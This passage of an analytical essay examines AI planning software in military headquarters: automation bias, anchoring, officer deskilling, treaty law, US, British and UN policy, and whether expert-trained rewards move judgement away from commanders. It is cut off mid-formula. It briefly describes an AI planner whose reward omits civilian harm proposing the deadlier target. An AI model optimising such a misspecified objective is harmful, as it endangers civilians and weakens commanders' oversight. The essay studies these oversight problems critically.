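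Extra time does not help a staff much if its information comes from the planner. Suppose the planner misses an enemy reserve in 10 percent of cases, and a staff working from its own reports would miss it in 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 2 percent of cases (0.10 × 0.20). If the staff reads only the planner's summary, it misses the reserve whenever the planner does, which is 10 percent of the time. The people who reviewed the school in Minab as a target seem to have had a similar problem.

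Another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios concerns a change of watch. The software gives the incoming officer an up-to-date picture of the battlefield, but mixes what sensors observed with what it inferred. If the map marks an enemy company in a wood, the officer cannot tell whether a drone saw it or the software inferred it. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, would be to label each mark with its source and time and let the officer choose to see only direct observations.

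Staffs also lose information when they stop talking to each other. In a third scenario, separate AI agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each part makes sense alone, but the parts use different timetables. At the river, the strike agent might have the guns firing at five in the morning while the supply agent has the ammunition for them arriving at noon. Officers who drafted the parts would probably have found the conflict while putting them together. If software combines the parts, someone has to check for such conflicts deliberately.

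### Three similar plans and a missing fourth

Anchoring is the tendency to judge from whatever starting point one is given. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel's number was irrelevant, and people probably knew it. A machine planner's shortlist is relevant and looks like careful work, so it may be even harder to set aside.

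Suppose the planner proposes the first three of these plans for the river, and nobody thinks of the fourth:

| Plan | Road open | Vehicles lost | Chance of losing the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: storm the bridge at dawn | Day 6 | 14 | 30% |
| B: storm the bridge at dusk | Day 6 | 12 | 30% |
| C: storm the bridge at dawn behind smoke | Day 7 | 10 | 25% |
| D: build a floating bridge downstream and attack from the south | Day 9 | 6 | 5% |

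The staff compares A, B and C, argues about the smoke and recommends C. C would lose four fewer vehicles than A, so the staff feels that it has improved the plan. D would lose four fewer than C, would almost certainly save the bridge and would still meet the ten-day deadline. An officer who checked every figure in the first three rows might find nothing wrong. To find D, the commander would have to ask why A, B and C all use the bridge.

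The aircraft experiments could not test for this kind of mistake because people had only two possible answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. With a plan, errors of omission may matter more. When Scale AI's researchers tested language models on mission analysis, most failures were things the models had left out. No public experiment seems to have measured how often a staff notices that a machine's shortlist lacks a good option.

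It is also harder for a commander to reject a plan when he has no alternative. If he rejects options A, B and C with an hour left, he may have no plan at all. He may also worry about blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. Approving the recommended plan can feel like letting the process run, while overruling it is plainly the commander's own act. If he overrules the machine and loses, the inquiry will find the machine's recommendation in the records. But the Patriot officer's case suggests that following the machine may not protect him from blame either.

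### What officers did with a language model

During the 2024–25 academic year, a few students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, used a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) describe the results in *Human-Machine Planning*, using surveys and the supplier's usage records. Chapa taught at the college and Cantu was one of its graduates.

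The students used the model most during mission analysis, when they were looking for ideas, and less as they turned those ideas into a plan. The few who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly. They may have learned to ask better questions, or students who got poor answers may have stopped using it. Many students were enthusiastic at first but had little experience with such tools and could not get useful results.

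Specialists found little use for the model in their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, the staffs were big enough for many students to work in their own specialities. These students felt little need to consult the model, and when they did, its answers often repeated what they already knew. Students also tended to ask each other before using the software.

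Officers seem most likely to rely on a model where they are least able to judge it, which is a problem for review. An artillery officer who asks for a supply plan may not notice that it needs twice as many trucks as the brigade has, and the logistics officer who would notice never sees the draft. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this pattern, since people who did well during practice were less willing to change their answers.

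Chapa and Cantu recommend rebuilding planning teams around the model, with fixed points where everyone compares their own analysis with its output. This would bring the specialists back in. But if they see the model's draft before forming a view, they may anchor on it, and a team that spends its time on the software may talk less. The students habitually asked each other questions, which gave them a source of judgement independent of the machine.

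The exercises did not measure whether the model improved the plans, and Chapa and Cantu do not report how many students used it or how many errors the students caught. Language models have improved greatly since then, so specialists might now find the models' answers less obvious.

### Who will be the experts of 2040?

Some of the captains who draft plans today will be colonels approving them in 2040. Others will have retired and may be helping to train new planning systems. If software writes most of the drafts in the meantime, both headquarters and the suppliers of these systems could run short of people who can tell whether a plan is good.

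Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medicine for ways that using AI might harm officers' planning skills. A captain who has never worked out a crossing timetable may never learn how (never-skilling). One who learns from faulty drafts may pick up their faults, such as leaving the bridging vehicles at the back of the column (mis-skilling). A major who once planned crossings well may lose the ability without practice (deskilling). They rely mostly on research in medicine and education, because there is little direct evidence about officers.

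The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

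That is a large drop in a short time, but the software may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not assign patients at random to examinations with and without AI, so the two groups may have differed. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

The result is also hard to apply to officers. A doctor looks for the same kind of growth several times a day, while a staff officer may plan a river crossing once in a career. Planning also depends more on combining many people's knowledge than on spotting something on a screen. Officers' skills may fade faster because they are rarely used, or may last longer because officers can practise in exercises with the software switched off. The doctors already had their skills before they used the software,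 so the study provides no evidence on never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place), which is probably the greater danger for today's captains.

Patriot crews are a closer comparison. Hawley observed that operators lose basic proficiency as automation takes over hands-on work, and that the Army moved people to new posts before they became truly proficient. He also rejected the common belief that automation reduces the need for training. Someone who steps in only when the system fails has to understand both the job and the system, but gets little practice with either.

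Supporters of automation can reply that much staff work teaches little. Canter (2026), who has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies, thinks agencies could automate many of their charts, papers and briefings. But in *Automating the Action Officer* he also warns that automating too much would weaken critical thinking and the chain of accountability. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the related hope that people could leave technical details to machines and spend more time on strategic choices.

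Automation makes sense for formatting slides, but working out some of the details of a plan teaches judgement. A captain who has underestimated how long a bridging company needs, and had to explain the mistake to a colonel, will probably question a timetable that looks too short. An army could automate the slides and still require captains to work out timetables by hand in exercises. This would make exercises slower, which may be hard to defend when other headquarters are boasting about their speed.

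### Which remedies work

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with better design and procedures. Armed forces usually start with training, but its results are mixed. The cadets did better than the public, perhaps partly because of their education, while the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice even after a course on AI.

The Army's experience is more discouraging. In 2005 and 2006 it prepared a unit to test improved Patriot software. Hawley's team found that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. By 2017 the Army had added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in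 tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Crews therefore seem to need practice with mistakes they have not seen before. A planning school could plant different faults in the drafts that students review, such as a missing reserve in one and an impossible fuel delivery in another. The share of faults found would also measure how well students review. A staff that finds 12 of 20 catches about 60 percent of faults of that kind, which is more useful for a commander to know than who attended the course. The method works best if instructors also include sound plans, because otherwise students could score well by rejecting everything.

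Certification helps only if it measures the right skill. According to Hawley, Patriot training before 2003 focused on certifying crews for duty, and the Army judged readiness by how well they carried out set drills. Certification showed that a crew could follow the procedure, but little about whether it would question a false missile track. For a planning system, a useful test would require officers to find faults in unfamiliar plans within a realistic time limit. Richard and colleagues point out that people have to keep updating their understanding of a system that changes, so the certificate should probably expire after a major software update.

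Delaying the machine's advice gives people a chance to form their own view. In all the aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw the machine's suggestion, yet some still changed right answers to wrong ones. Because nobody saw the suggestion first, the results cannot establish how much the delay helped. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

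Delay may therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. It seems more worthwhile in planning than in X-ray reading, because a staff's early ideas add options to the list. At the river, four officers could spend twenty minutes sketching crossings before anyone opened the planner's draft. If one of them thought of the floating bridge, the staff would have plan D to compare with the other three. A headquarters could also have the planner work out the officers' sketches in full, so that the planner's own plans did not win merely because they were more polished.

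Commanders have long assigned someone to argue against a plan, but no public experiment appears to have tested this practice on plans made by AI. The simulated critics in Vidra and colleagues' experiment did not clearly make plans hold up better against the enemy. A human dissenter might do better with permission to halt the plan, and with separate reports and time to study them, so that he isn't working from the same summary as everyone else. It may also help to ask him for a fourth plan instead of a list of objections, because the staff can compare a plan with the planner's three options but can easily note an objection without acting on it.

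Hawley points to organisations that stay alert for years, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their people expect things to go wrong and look for small signs of it. He thinks Patriot units could learn from them, but warns that this wariness is hard to keep up, and that several of these organisations had to develop subcultures that often put them at odds with their larger services.

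Suppliers often propose that the machine explain its plans. Richard and colleagues report that greater transparency tends to improve people's awareness and performance, but that explanations alone are often not enough. Explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or only make an answer sound more plausible. A fluent paragraph on why plan C protects the bridge better than plan A could make the commander more confident in C without giving him any information about plan D.

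## What law and policy require of human judgement

A headquarters might not give its officers separate reports, practice at finding faults and time to check a plan unless someone requires it, because doing so takes money and slows planning. The law of armed conflict already places duties on people who plan attacks, whatever software they use. Governments have added their own policies, and states have argued at the United Nations for more than ten years about rules for autonomous weapons.

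### What Article 57 asks of a commander

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on choosing and attacking targets. Its Article 57 lists precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the US law of war manual contains similar precautions.

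The article does not forbid a commander to use a machine's plan. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and when the United Kingdom joined the treaty, it declared that they have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

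Suppose the planner for the river crossing lists a warehouse among its twelve targets, but yesterday's drone photographs show families moving in. If the staff had the photographs on another screen and had time to look, the commander cannot excuse the strike by saying that the planner never received them. His responsibility is less clear if the staff had no time because he allowed ten minutes for approval when he could have allowed two days. "Feasible" depends on the circumstances, including time, and the article does not settle whether a headquarters may use a shortage of time it created as an excuse. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the check was feasible during those two days.

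The duty to choose the target that endangers civilians less is harder to meet, because the commander has to know that he has a choice. Suppose the force could delay enemy reserves equally well by striking a rail junction in the town, with perhaps 15 civilian deaths, or a road outside it, with perhaps two. The law requires the commander to choose the road, but an AI planner whose reward has no term for civilian harm may propose only the junction.

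Adding such a term would help but could not replace the commander's judgement. If a reward function gives 100 points for opening the road and subtracts 5 for each expected civilian death, the model will choose plans that open the road with up to 19 expected deaths, regardless of how much the road matters that day. The law requires people to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage of a particular attack. The commander can use the software's estimate of the deaths but must decide whether they are excessive.

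Software may also increase what the law requires. If a program can compare every target with recent images in five minutes, the check becomes feasible for a staff that never had time to do it by hand. A commander who had the program but did not use it might struggle to explain that decision.

### Whether the people who train a planner count as planners

Article 57 applies to staff officers who select targets as well as to the commander, because they too are planning an attack. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties go. Switzerland joined the protocol with a reservation that limited the duties to commanders at battalion level and above, and withdrew the reservation in 2005. That disagreement was about rank within an army and did not address the people who train its AI tools.

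A retired officer who grades practice plans is almost certainly not planning an attack, because no operation exists yet. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on a related question, when civilians take a direct part in hostilities, supports this reading. Under it, general training does not count as direct participation, but training for a particular, predetermined attack can. By analogy, a contractor who adjusts the planner the night before the crossing, using the real terrain and target list, may well be helping to plan the attack. So may an analyst who marks one building on the far bank as an enemy headquarters, since the staff will rely on that label to verify the target.

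A case from 1999 suggests what might happen if a trainer's mistake killed civilians. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States paid compensation.

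The state therefore paid for the mistake, but nobody was tried. A court might treat a mistake by a badly trained AI planner in much the same way, since the commander relied on an apparently sound source and the trainers never saw the target. But the committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Buying a planner without asking what it had learned, and from whom, arguably falls short of that duty.

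### Reviewing a planner that keeps changing

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Normally, lawyers study the design and test results and approve the weapon, perhaps with restrictions.

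Lawyers can argue either way about whether planning software needs such a review. "Means or method of warfare" is a broader phrase than "weapon", and a program that decides where and when an army attacks has more effect on civilians than many new kinds of shell. On the other hand, maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and nobody expects a legal review of them. The treaty contains no dividing line, but a sensible one might be whether the software recommends particular targets or ways of attacking them.

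If a state did review its planner, it would have to test what the planner proposes, because reading the code would reveal little. Suppose one plan in 100 contains an unlawful strike. Lawyers who examined 100 plans would have a 37 percent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 plans, the chance would fall to 5 percent. But the result would apply only to the version tested. If the supplier retrained the model every two weeks, lawyers would have to examine 7,800 plans a year, 300 for each of 26 versions. A state would probably run automated checks on each version and call in the lawyers when the results changed, so the choice of checks would be very important.

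*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes a clause in the June 2026 draft of the UN text on autonomous weapons. The clause called for a review whenever a state changed an existing weapon in a way that affected how it identified, selected or engaged targets. The final text does not include it. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, had argued in March that a key part of meaningful human control is that people adequately understand a system's effects where they use it. A review of a system's first version cannot give a staff that understanding of a much later one.

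### American policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive them. The Pentagon must retest a weapon if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning.

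In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation. It added that people need not control the weapon manually, provided they are involved in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use it. Operational planning largely covers those decisions, but the directive applies only to weapons, not to the software that drafts plans.

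The Pentagon now wants AI to do more of this work. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that included a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another project covers simulations, including the feedback between simulated and real operations. Hegseth also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If a legal team had to examine 300 plans in that time, it would need to review ten every day.

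The strategy addresses what suppliers teach their models, but its rules are aimed at political bias. It rules out models with ideological "tuning" that would interfere with truthful answers, and calls for tests of objectivity when the Pentagon buys models. A test for political bias would probably not detect that a planning model had learned from its trainers to avoid night operations.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The 2024 defence act required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 act added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In the 2026 act, Congress asked to be told about waivers of the directive and told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop standards for assessing AI models.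 Those standards could eventually cover planning software, depending on what the team decides to measure.

### Who may limit military use

Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

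*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

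Hegseth's strategy matches the government's position in court. It calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use", which would leave limits on military use to the law and the government. A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The argument against it is that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is unsettled, as it is for planning software.

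The majority's reasoning could also apply to training. If a supplier can influence a model enough to endanger an operation, the veterans it employs can influence which plans a commander sees. The customer can read in the contract what the supplier refuses to allow, but may never learn what the veterans preferred.

### The American and Chinese statements

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

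"Military decisions" would include a commander's choice of plan, so Bessent's version covers more of planning than Directive 3000.09 does. But neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, and even a person who approves a plan in ten seconds would count as "involved". The two countries had been more specific in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

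### The United Nations talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It defined these as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator.

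A program that only drafts the river plan does not meet that definition, but it might if the headquarters connects it to armed drones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station sending data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser and depends on what the combination can do. Read literally, it could cover parts of a network merely because they can contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting, and those parts might then need an Article 36 review. But the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same as the old.

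On the last day the chair also recorded an understanding about a "specific group of targets", according to a UN transcript. The phrase means targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a general class is still an autonomous weapon. At the river, that would include drones sent against any armoured vehicle, but not drones sent against four bridging vehicles that the staff had identified. However, if the AI planner picked the four vehicles and the commander approved the list without looking at it, it is hard to say that the commander determined the targets. The chair's explanation does not deal with that case.

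States argued at length about a change in word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", whereas the September text refers to "control and human judgement". Some states feared that the new order would allow control without people. Hankyoreh 21 reports how Pakistan distinguished the two ideas in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

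The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of exchanges between delegates. The British delegate said that human control is only one of several kinds of control that may be necessary, as long as people make the judgements that Article 57 requires. She warned against focusing on a single moment in a system's life. Israel's delegate said people might exercise judgement through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously.

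Israel's list of ways to exercise human judgement is the most favourable to expert feedback because it includes system design. If system design counts, officers who taught a planning AI to avoid villages have exercised some human judgement. Bangladesh objected that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural". The ICRC took a middle position, accepting that the law does not always require direct control of the weapon but saying that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Officers cannot exercise that control by training the AI.

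The June draft would have required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable enough for the states using them. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of talks. None of the four terms is in the final text. Russia, India and Israel had objected that some of them were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, and defined traceability as recording, preserving and being able to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

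Italy wanted to keep traceability and explainability because they help people find bias, a strong argument for a planning AI. To find out why a column moved in daylight, an investigator would need records leading back to the officer whose advice became a rule. The chair later said, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the agreed measures still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A staff could perhaps meet that requirement through testing alone, without learning where the behaviour came from.

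It is also unclear whether the text adds anything to the law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair had earlier moved the clause on human judgement from the part that restates existing law to one specific to autonomous weapons, but Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the clause creates no new legal standard. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, judged that the report mostly repeats existing law. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found it incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

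Those negotiations did not start, although most states at the convention's review conference in November wanted a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the final night. At two in the morning, the plan was to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts, and by half past three the plan was only to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

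### British rules

British policy covers planning software more clearly, because it applies to AI throughout defence, not only to weapons. The main document, Joint Service Publication 936, is a Ministry of Defence directive that calls for "appropriate human oversight". Its current wording dates from November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army education site. The broader policy behind the directive, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), aims for meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context.

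Under that policy, people must define how they will exercise control throughout a system's life and make sure the right individuals understand the system and its outputs. Those responsible for it must also reduce unintended bias and harm, both when forces first receive it and as it learns or changes. If the river planner kept proposing dawn assaults after an update, a British headquarters would have grounds to ask the supplier why. But "appropriate" is as imprecise in the British policy as in the American one, and most of the policy's effect depends on how strictly officials apply it.

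### Which rules cover the people who train the system

One question can be put to each of these rules: does it cover who trains the system, and on whose judgement?

| Rule | Whose judgement it requires | What it covers about training |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | People who plan or decide on an attack | Nothing directly |
| Article 36 | The state that develops or acquires the weapon | Nothing directly, though a review could examine it |
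| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators of weapons | New tests if learning changes a weapon |
| US strategy, January 2026 | No particular person's | Ideological tuning |
| US-China statements | Humans in general | Nothing |
| UN text, September 2026 | People who use autonomous weapons | Reducing risks during a weapon's life |
| British policy | People responsible throughout a system's life | Bias and harm as a system learns |

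None of the rules sets qualifications for the experts, requires a record of their disagreements or gives a commander the right to see either. The American and British policies come closest to doing so. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for auditable data sources. But a supplier could record that a model learned from 12,000 comparisons collected in 2025 without recording that every officer who made them came from an armoured unit and retired before 2017.

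States have also been careful to protect suppliers' secrets. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should require anyone to share source code or training data. A headquarters that wants to know whose judgement its planning AI learned from will therefore usually have to ask for that information in the contract.

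## Whether expert feedback preserves human judgement or moves it

Suppose the contract works, and the supplier of the river planner hands over a full list of the forty retired officers who trained it, with their branches, last postings and years of service. The headquarters would then know whose judgement it had bought, but its officers could still disagree about whether human judgement remained central to their planning. An optimist would point out that people taught the model its preferences and that a commander approves every plan. A pessimist could accept both facts and object that the trainers never saw this river and the commander had no part in the training.

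The dispute is easier to handle if one asks four questions about each judgement in a plan: who made it, when, what facts they had and what responsibility they carried for the result. The staff captain who strikes out the ford and the retired engineer officer who graded practice plans both exercise human judgement, but their judgements differ on all four points. The retired officer will probably never hear how the real crossing went.

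The four answers can change independently. An army could have serving officers train the model, which would change whose judgement it learned, but the officers would still be judging an imaginary war.

### What feedback can preserve

The optimists' best examples come from units that would otherwise lack an expert. Leonard (2026), in *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central*, describes prototypes that American service members are building at MIT. One, called RAVEN, is for engineers who investigate satellite faults by piecing together fragments of data and old documents. Some of these engineers have memorised their own fixes, which can be lost when they change posts. Another prototype searches decades of flight-test records for hazards and cites a source for each recommendation. Similarly, a brigade with no experience of river crossings could benefit from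 the advice of an engineer who has done several.

Expertise encoded in software goes out of date, as Smack's founder admits his own does. This is less of a problem for the MIT prototypes, because they retrieve documents and a user can see how old each source is. An AI planner trained on thousands of comparisons can't cite the officer behind a preference. The claim that software preserves scarce experience is therefore more convincing for retrieval systems than for trained reward models.

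Software can also free people from drudgery. Cyber protection teams take three or four months to plan a mission, and a team member told Leonard that about 75 percent of the work is analysing requirements, writing reports and giving briefings. Leonard's software drafts the plans and reports, and the user accepts or rejects each change. Some of this work, such as formatting a briefing, is drudgery, but a staff finds out what its problem is by analysing the requirements. Leonard also expects teams to use the time they save to take on more missions, which would leave them no more time to think about each one.

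Officials and suppliers add that the decision stays with people. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College study, predicts that armies will gain more from systems that preserve responsibility and expose uncertainty than from replacing military judgement with faster computation. (A note below it says that AI helped to create the text.) Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* goes further, describing continuous human intelligence as "core infrastructure" rather than a temporary phase of training, and calling for people to be at the centre of system design as well as at the controls. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this, since supplying human feedback is part of its business. The same paper concedes that the human role in tools such as planning agents "remains to be fully defined", including two of the four questions: when people should exercise judgement and what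 they are accountable for.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, an American defence college in Hawaii, makes a better argument about responsibility. People under stress have always made opaque decisions, shaped by fear, poor memory and lack of time, so the critics' complaint that nobody can see inside an AI model applies to people too. Software can at least record the information it used and the options it rejected, and an inquiry can use that record to hold a commander to account. A log from the night before the crossing would probably be more reliable than the commander's memory of that night a year later.

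However, the log starts only when the headquarters switches the planner on. It can show that the commander saw the night ford and rejected it, but only comparable training records from the supplier could show which plans the model had learned never to propose and which officers taught it that. Without those records, it becomes easier to hold the commander to account, but not the officers whose feedback trained the model.

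### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give the preservation case an economic basis. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a tank or whether a road will flood. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. A simple formula separates the two:

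value of a plan = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome × how much it matters)

Machine learning makes it easier to estimate how likely each outcome is, which increases the need for someone to judge how much each outcome matters. An army that can forecast the results of a hundred river crossings needs clearer views on the relative importance of bridges, losses and time than one that can forecast three.

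In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they sorted military work by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

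They expected full automation in the first box and thought that most operations would fall outside it.

The theory is harder to apply once experts have written their judgement into a reward. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if someone can specify a judgement in advance, it can apply to many situations, and decisions will tend to concentrate at the top of the organisation. They imagine a commander whose machines faithfully carry out his wishes. When a supplier's veterans set the reward, judgement still becomes more valuable, as the theory predicts, but decisions concentrate in the company that sells it, which is outside the chain of command.

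A reward model also blurs the line between prediction and judgement. Lindsay has pointed out that you cannot decide whether to take an umbrella from a weather forecast alone, because the decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet. But a model trained on the choices of 12,000 people can usually predict whether you will take one. Its output looks like a judgement, although it is a prediction of other people's judgements. Making prediction more accessible might therefore not raise the demand for human judgement, because a headquarters that gets the veterans' priorities with its software may see less need to work out its own.

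The table suggests why that would be a mistake. Planning for a future war between great powers belongs in the bottom right-hand box, with strategy and command, because there is very little data on such a war. A numerical reward makes the judgement look defined, which moves the task up to the box where automation is risky, without improving anyone's understanding of the war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay reply that an enemy facing a machine good at one problem will try to change the problem. If the enemy shelters among displaced families at the ford, no one's earlier weights settle what to do, and an officer on the spot must decide. They conclude that even junior personnel will need to understand politics and local conditions well enough to guide the software. Their account of what an army would need is convincing, but it does not show that armies will pay for that many well-educated people when the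 drafts already look finished.

### Where the judgement goes

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a targeting team whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights one building. The commander still decides, but only about that building. Talbert objects that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before he has weighed any alternatives. Perry World House similarly describes AI as pushing elements of judgement "deeper into the system".

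A defender could answer that staffs have always filtered options. A colonel who hears three courses of action knows that his officers considered others. But he can ask what they rejected and why, and a major who disagreed with the choice can speak to him informally. Planning software could offer something similar by keeping its rejected drafts for the staff to review, though this would not recover plans it never generated.

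Making judgements earlier has advantages that the pessimists tend to overlook. Retired officers grading plans are rested, can argue for a week and have no career at stake in the operation. If fear and haste make human decisions worse, a judgement made calmly two years earlier may be better than one made in a command post at four in the morning. But the graders know less about the operation, as with all prior control, and they can accept the loss of 14 vehicles more easily because the vehicles are not real. Early judgement is better suited to rules that hold in almost any operation, such as bringing enough fuel, than to deciding how many lives to risk for a particular bridge.

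Turning an argument into weights has advantages too, if people can read the weights. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a planner and an AI agent who spend an hour weighing civilian harm against the military advantage of a cyberattack on an air-defence network. The attack could also cut hospital data links. In their model, a formula adjusts how much authority the machine has:

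rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

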